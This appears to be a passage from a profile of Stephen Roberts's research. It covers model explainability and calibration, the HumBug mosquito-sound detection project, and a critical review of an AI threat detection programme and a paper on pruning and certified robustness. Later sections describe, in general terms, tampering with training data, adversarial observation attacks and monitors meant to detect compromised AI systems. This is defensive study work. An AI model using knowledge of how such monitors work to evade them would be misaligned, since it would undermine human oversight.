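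Roberts distinguished between interpretability and explainability. A model is interpretable if people can inspect its workings and trace how it reached an answer, and explainable if they can grasp the underlying reason. An interpretable model of a falling ball might show thousands of values for the ball's motion, while an explanation would be that energy is conserved. Roberts said most models are not explainable, and that he himself struggles to understand what the weights in a neural network mean.

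In an undated essay for Somerville College, Roberts was more ambitious about what machines could do. He wanted them to combine text, images, sensor readings and other data into "interpretable quantitative summaries", and search for relationships that would help people decide quickly. He also promised "intelligence, decision-making and knowledge extraction at a scale beyond human".

These aims are compatible if the machine summarises and a person decides. But a person can't check a summary against billions of data streams, and may end up approving whatever the machine recommends. Roberts does not explain in the essay how to prevent this, and his 2019 promise to keep humans in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop may still know too little to disagree with the machine.

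### When to rely on a model

An explanation can help people find faults in a model. If it shows that a fraud model flags claims mainly because of the customer's postcode, staff can see that something is wrong. But a convincing explanation does not show that a model is accurate. Roberts describes explainability as an "aha" moment, and people can have one about a false explanation. Conservation of energy is a good explanation of the falling ball because physicists have tested it, not because it feels right.

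Uncertainty estimates are easier to test. If a model gives many claims a 15% chance of being fraudulent, about 15% of them should turn out to be fraudulent. A model is well calibrated if this holds at every level of probability.

Suppose an investigation costs £200 and always exposes fraud if there is any, which saves £2,000. Investigating then makes sense when the probability of fraud is above 10%. If the insurer estimates the probability at 15%, it expects to save £300. But if only 5% of these claims are really fraudulent, the expected saving is £100, so the insurer loses an average of £100 per investigation and investigates 19 honest customers for every fraud it finds.

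Calibration is not enough either. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which to investigate. A well-calibrated model may also become poorly calibrated when fraudsters change their methods.

Warwick Business School argues that practical trust depends more on whether a system behaves coherently across situations, responds to challenges and corrects its mistakes. This is a useful addition because people can test behaviour without understanding a model's weights. But a system can be consistently wrong, and the school accepts that studying a system's internal workings still matters for safety. The Smith Institute adds that people must be able to challenge and override a system's recommendations. They need time and independent information to do this. For example, a sonar operator who hears only the sounds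 the software ranks highly will not notice what it missed.

In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. Basic measures already exist for a narrower system such as Aioi's fraud model: how many frauds it misses, how many honest claims it flags and how well its probabilities match the outcomes. Mind Foundry's case study includes none of these figures, so outsiders can't judge how far to rely on the model.

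## AI for science and the security of AI systems, 2021 to 2026

After leaving the Oxford-Man Institute in 2021, Roberts helped run programmes that bring machine learning into the natural sciences, and another that studies attacks on AI systems.

### Fellowships and doctoral training

Roberts co-leads Oxford's part of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science programme, according to the Oxford Martin School. The programme pays postdoctoral researchers to use AI in the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. In October 2022, Oxford became one of nine universities to run the fellowships, and its first ten fellows arrived the next year, according to the University of Oxford. Another 15 followed in 2024 and ten more in 2025, according to the university's *Oxford welcomes new Schmidt AI in Science Fellows* (2025). The university expects to host about 55 fellows over six years and is offering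 up to 13 two-year fellowships from April 2027.

Roberts has a smaller part in Intelligent Earth, a doctoral training centre in AI for the environment. The centre says it has over £15 million in funding and plans to train almost 100 doctoral students over eight years. Its director, the physicist Philip Stier, argued in a University of Oxford announcement (2023) that separate training in environmental science and data science had created a bottleneck. *The CDT Training Programme* (Stier, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) lists Roberts, without a title, among eight academics.

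Roberts co-directs the Oxford unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Through the unit, Oxford researchers and their doctoral students can work with groups elsewhere in Europe.

### HumBug: from a recording to a species

HumBug identifies mosquitoes by the sound of their wings. Roberts is its co-principal investigator, according to HumBug's *Prof Stephen Roberts, FREng*. The project's website dates its first phase to 2020–2024, but the project grew out of the 2014 Google award, and the team was making recordings by 2016.

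There are more than 3,500 species of mosquito, and only about 40 are truly dangerous carriers of human malaria. Health workers need to know which ones are present, but a standard survey method is to catch mosquitoes as they land on a person's skin, which is slow and exposes the collector to disease. Kiskin, Sinka and colleagues (2021), in *HumBugDB*, a paper that Roberts co-wrote, described a cheaper system:

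1. A budget smartphone sits in an adapted bed net. Mosquitoes looking for the sleeper fly close to it, and an app records them.
2. The app sends the recording to a server, where software removes human speech.
3. The software cuts the sound into windows of about two seconds and turns each into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time.
4. A neural network estimates the probability that each window contains a mosquito, and how uncertain that estimate is.
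5. The software filters out doubtful detections.
6. A second network gives each remaining window a probability for every species it covers.

To measure uncertainty, the program runs a window through the network 30 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. If every run gives a 50% chance of a mosquito, the network consistently rates the sound as ambiguous. If half the runs give 100% and the other half 0%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty comes from the network, often because the sound is unlike its training data. Kiskin and colleagues separate these cases with mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero bits in the first case and one bit in the second.

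### The HumBugDB dataset

HumBugDB contains 20 hours of mosquito sound and 15 hours of background noise from five countries. About 18 of the 20 hours have species labels, covering 36 species.

The first detection test used phones in bed nets in Tanzania. Volunteers slept under the nets, and laboratory-bred mosquitoes were released into experimental huts. The best network had a 98.5% chance of ranking a random window with a mosquito above a random window without one, compared with 50% for guessing. At its normal threshold, the network found 86% of the mosquito windows and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the others.

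The test results make the problem look closer to solved than it is, because almost half of the test windows contained mosquitoes. Kiskin and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 2% of their 2,000 hours of bed-net recordings did. At 1.5%, 150 of every 10,000 windows would contain mosquitoes. The network would find 128 of them but also flag 158 windows with no mosquito, so most of its alarms would be false. It would still be very useful to an expert who would otherwise have to listen to everything, but the false alarms explain why the system needs the extra filtering.

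The second test used a cage in a noisy home. The best score fell to 0.77, and no network found more than 34% of the mosquito windows. When the team trained a network on half of these recordings, it scored 0.915 on the other half. So the mosquitoes were detectable, but the earlier networks had not learned to find them in an unfamiliar place.

Kiskin and colleagues also tested species identification on the eight most common species in their wild Tanzanian recordings, using 1,049 mosquitoes for training and 353 for testing. The best network scored 0.927 overall, but did much better on common species than rare ones. On a stricter measure that penalises false alarms, it scored 0.81 for *Anopheles arabiensis*, a major malaria carrier, where guessing would score about 0.36. For a species with only 28 training examples, it scored 0.22, where guessing would score about 0.03. These mosquitoes were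 recorded flying in cups near a high-quality microphone, so the results do not show how well the system would identify species from recordings made by a cheap phone in a bed net.

### Learning the microphone instead of the mosquito

A later study that Roberts also co-authored suggests that some high scores in this field are misleading. In *Learning Domain-Robust Bioacoustic Representations for Mosquito Species Classification*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on several species recorded in Tanzania and one, *Aedes albopictus*, recorded only in Thailand. The network identified *albopictus* with 99.79% accuracy in new clips from the same sources, but accuracy fell to 41.40% on recordings from Brazil.

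Every *albopictus* clip in the training data came from Thailand, so the network could identify the species from the Thai background noise. Hou and colleagues changed the training score to favour similar internal representations for clips of the same species and for clips from different sources. Accuracy on the Brazilian recordings rose to 74.92%, though the network still misclassified about one in four clips. Accuracy on the familiar sources fell from 99.79% to 92.81%, but the improvement was worth this loss because the original accuracy depended partly on the background noise.

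### HumBug in people's homes

In an early comparison in Tanzania, HumBug reported that its phones detected fewer mosquitoes than nets baited with a human volunteer, but showed the insects' known pattern of activity through the night more clearly.

The system also needs people to switch on the phones and upload the recordings. For *What incentives encourage local communities to collect and upload mosquito sound data* (2023), Dam, Mponzi and colleagues gave phones and nets to 148 people in four Tanzanian villages for 14 weeks. One village received money, one text reminders, one both and one neither. In eight of the 14 weeks, people in the village with no incentive switched on their phones significantly more often than people in the village with both. But each incentive went to only one village, so the villages may simply have differed in enthusiasm.

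A 2022 trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo also had 148 participants. Storer, Messina and colleagues (2025) found in *Do monetary incentives encourage local communities* that $10 a month increased participation at first but had no effect in the second half. Roberts co-authored both studies, which show that households can run the system for months. The studies measured uploads but did not measure malaria.

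The second phase of the project, Humbug II, runs from September 2024 to February 2027 and looks for invasive insects in Britain, especially the Asian hornet and the Asian tiger mosquito (*Aedes albopictus*), the species in the shortcut experiment. King's College London leads this phase, and Roberts's department is a partner, according to the University of Oxford's *Enabling large-scale acoustic monitoring for invasive insect species*. Mind Foundry and Aioi's research laboratory are commercial partners. Fieldwork began in Jersey in March 2025, according to HumBug's *Latest news*.

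### Detecting attacks on AI systems

Roberts is a director of the Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection, announced in September 2024, as is the computer scientist Michael Goldsmith, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Michael Goldsmith*. The school's *New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries* (2024) named Sadie Creese, a professor of cybersecurity, as programme director.

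Prevention means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them, while detection means noticing that an attacker has already got in. For example, an insurer might restrict who can edit the training data for its fraud model. If someone gets past the restriction, the altered model may still handle nearly every claim correctly, so the insurer will need another way to detect the attack.

*The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection*, published by the Oxford Martin School, argues that most research has gone into prevention and that there are "no specific methods" to detect a compromised AI system. The second claim is too strong, because researchers had published ways to detect manipulated inputs and tampered models years earlier. However, a general monitor for AI systems in everyday use would be new.

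The programme's team planned to build such a monitor, which would run continuously and check a system's input data, its model and algorithms, and their interaction with the surrounding software and users. The team also planned a database of attacks and how different AI models respond to them. Measuring how many attacks a monitor misses requires testing it on known attacks.

One possible approach, close to Roberts's novelty detection of 1994, is to model the system's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. False alarms would be a worse problem than they were for the mosquito detector, because successful attacks should be much rarer than mosquitoes.

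The school's page describes the tool and the database as aims and lists no results, so it is unclear how much the team has built. A research post on the programme, advertised in the University of Oxford's *Research Associate on AI Threat Detection* (2024), was funded until 31 August 2026. The programme may have continued after that date.

### Pruning and certified robustness

Roberts's group has published related work on prevention. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn the most reward. Roberts is the third of its four authors. Benjamin Etheridge is a doctoral student of Roberts and Creese, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, and the Oxford Martin School funds another author. But the paper does not name the threat detection programme, so it may not be one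 of the programme's outputs.

Pruning a neural network means setting some of its weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee about the most damage that any attack of a certain kind can do. Here the attacker slightly alters what the program observes, such as a robot's sensor readings, but can't alter the robot's actual position. The guarantee is

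reward lost to the worst attack ≤ α c L ε

where ε is the largest change the attacker can make to an observation, and α and c depend on the task and on how the program chooses its actions. L is an upper limit on how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its input. It comes from multiplying together a measure of the size of the weights in each layer. Setting a weight to zero can never increase that measure, so pruning can never increase L or the guaranteed limit.

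The theorem assumes a network in which information flows in one direction, with activation functions that can amplify changes only up to a fixed factor. The program must choose actions either from a fixed list or from a bell curve of fixed width. The weights must also stay fixed apart from the pruning, because further training can make them larger and raise the limit again.

The title claims more than the theorem proves, because reducing the upper limit on the damage does not necessarily reduce the damage itself. For example, a network might copy its input x along two paths, multiply one copy by 2 and the other by −2, and add the results. The output is always zero, so tampering with x has no effect. If pruning removes the −2, the output becomes 2x and an attacker can change it, even though L falls from 4 to 2.8.

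The limit is also too loose to be useful in the paper's own experiments. With the settings for one of the simulated robots, the limit is about 5,900 × L times the largest reward available in a single step. But future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so no attack could reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 times that single-step reward. The limit is therefore informative only if L is below about 0.03, and a robot with an L that small would hardly react to its sensors. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be loose.

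### What pruning did in practice

Pedley and colleagues tested pruning on three simulated robots, with four kinds of attack and five training runs per setting. They pruned the networks gradually during training and chose the pruning level with the best average performance with and without attacks. The table compares removing the smallest weights with removing weights at random. A score of 1 means the pruned network performed as well as an unpruned network that was also trained to resist attacks.

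| Robot | Weights removed | Score without attack | Average score under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, smallest | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Hopper, random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Walker2d, smallest | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Walker2d, random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah, smallest | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

These gains are substantial, though choosing the best level after seeing the results makes them look larger than they are. Random pruning did better under attack on all three robots, which fits poorly with the paper's account. Pedley and colleagues expected removing the smallest weights to work best because it disturbs the network least, and they describe random pruning as the least reliable method.

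Pruning sometimes hurt performance. One of the other methods reduced Walker2d's score to 0.90 both with and without attacks, even at its best level. Across four pruning methods and three robots, the worst training run under attack scored below the unpruned baseline in seven of twelve cases, with a lowest score of 0.22. This comparison may be harsh, because the paper does not specify whether the baseline is also a worst run or an average, but it does not support the paper's claim that the gains persist across training runs.

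The experiments measured performance against only four attacks, and a cleverer attack could do more damage. They used small networks that read a few sensor values, so they are weak evidence about systems that process images or language. The guarantee covers tampering with observations, but not with the training data or the weights. Catching an attacker who alters those would require the kind of monitor that the threat detection programme set out to build.
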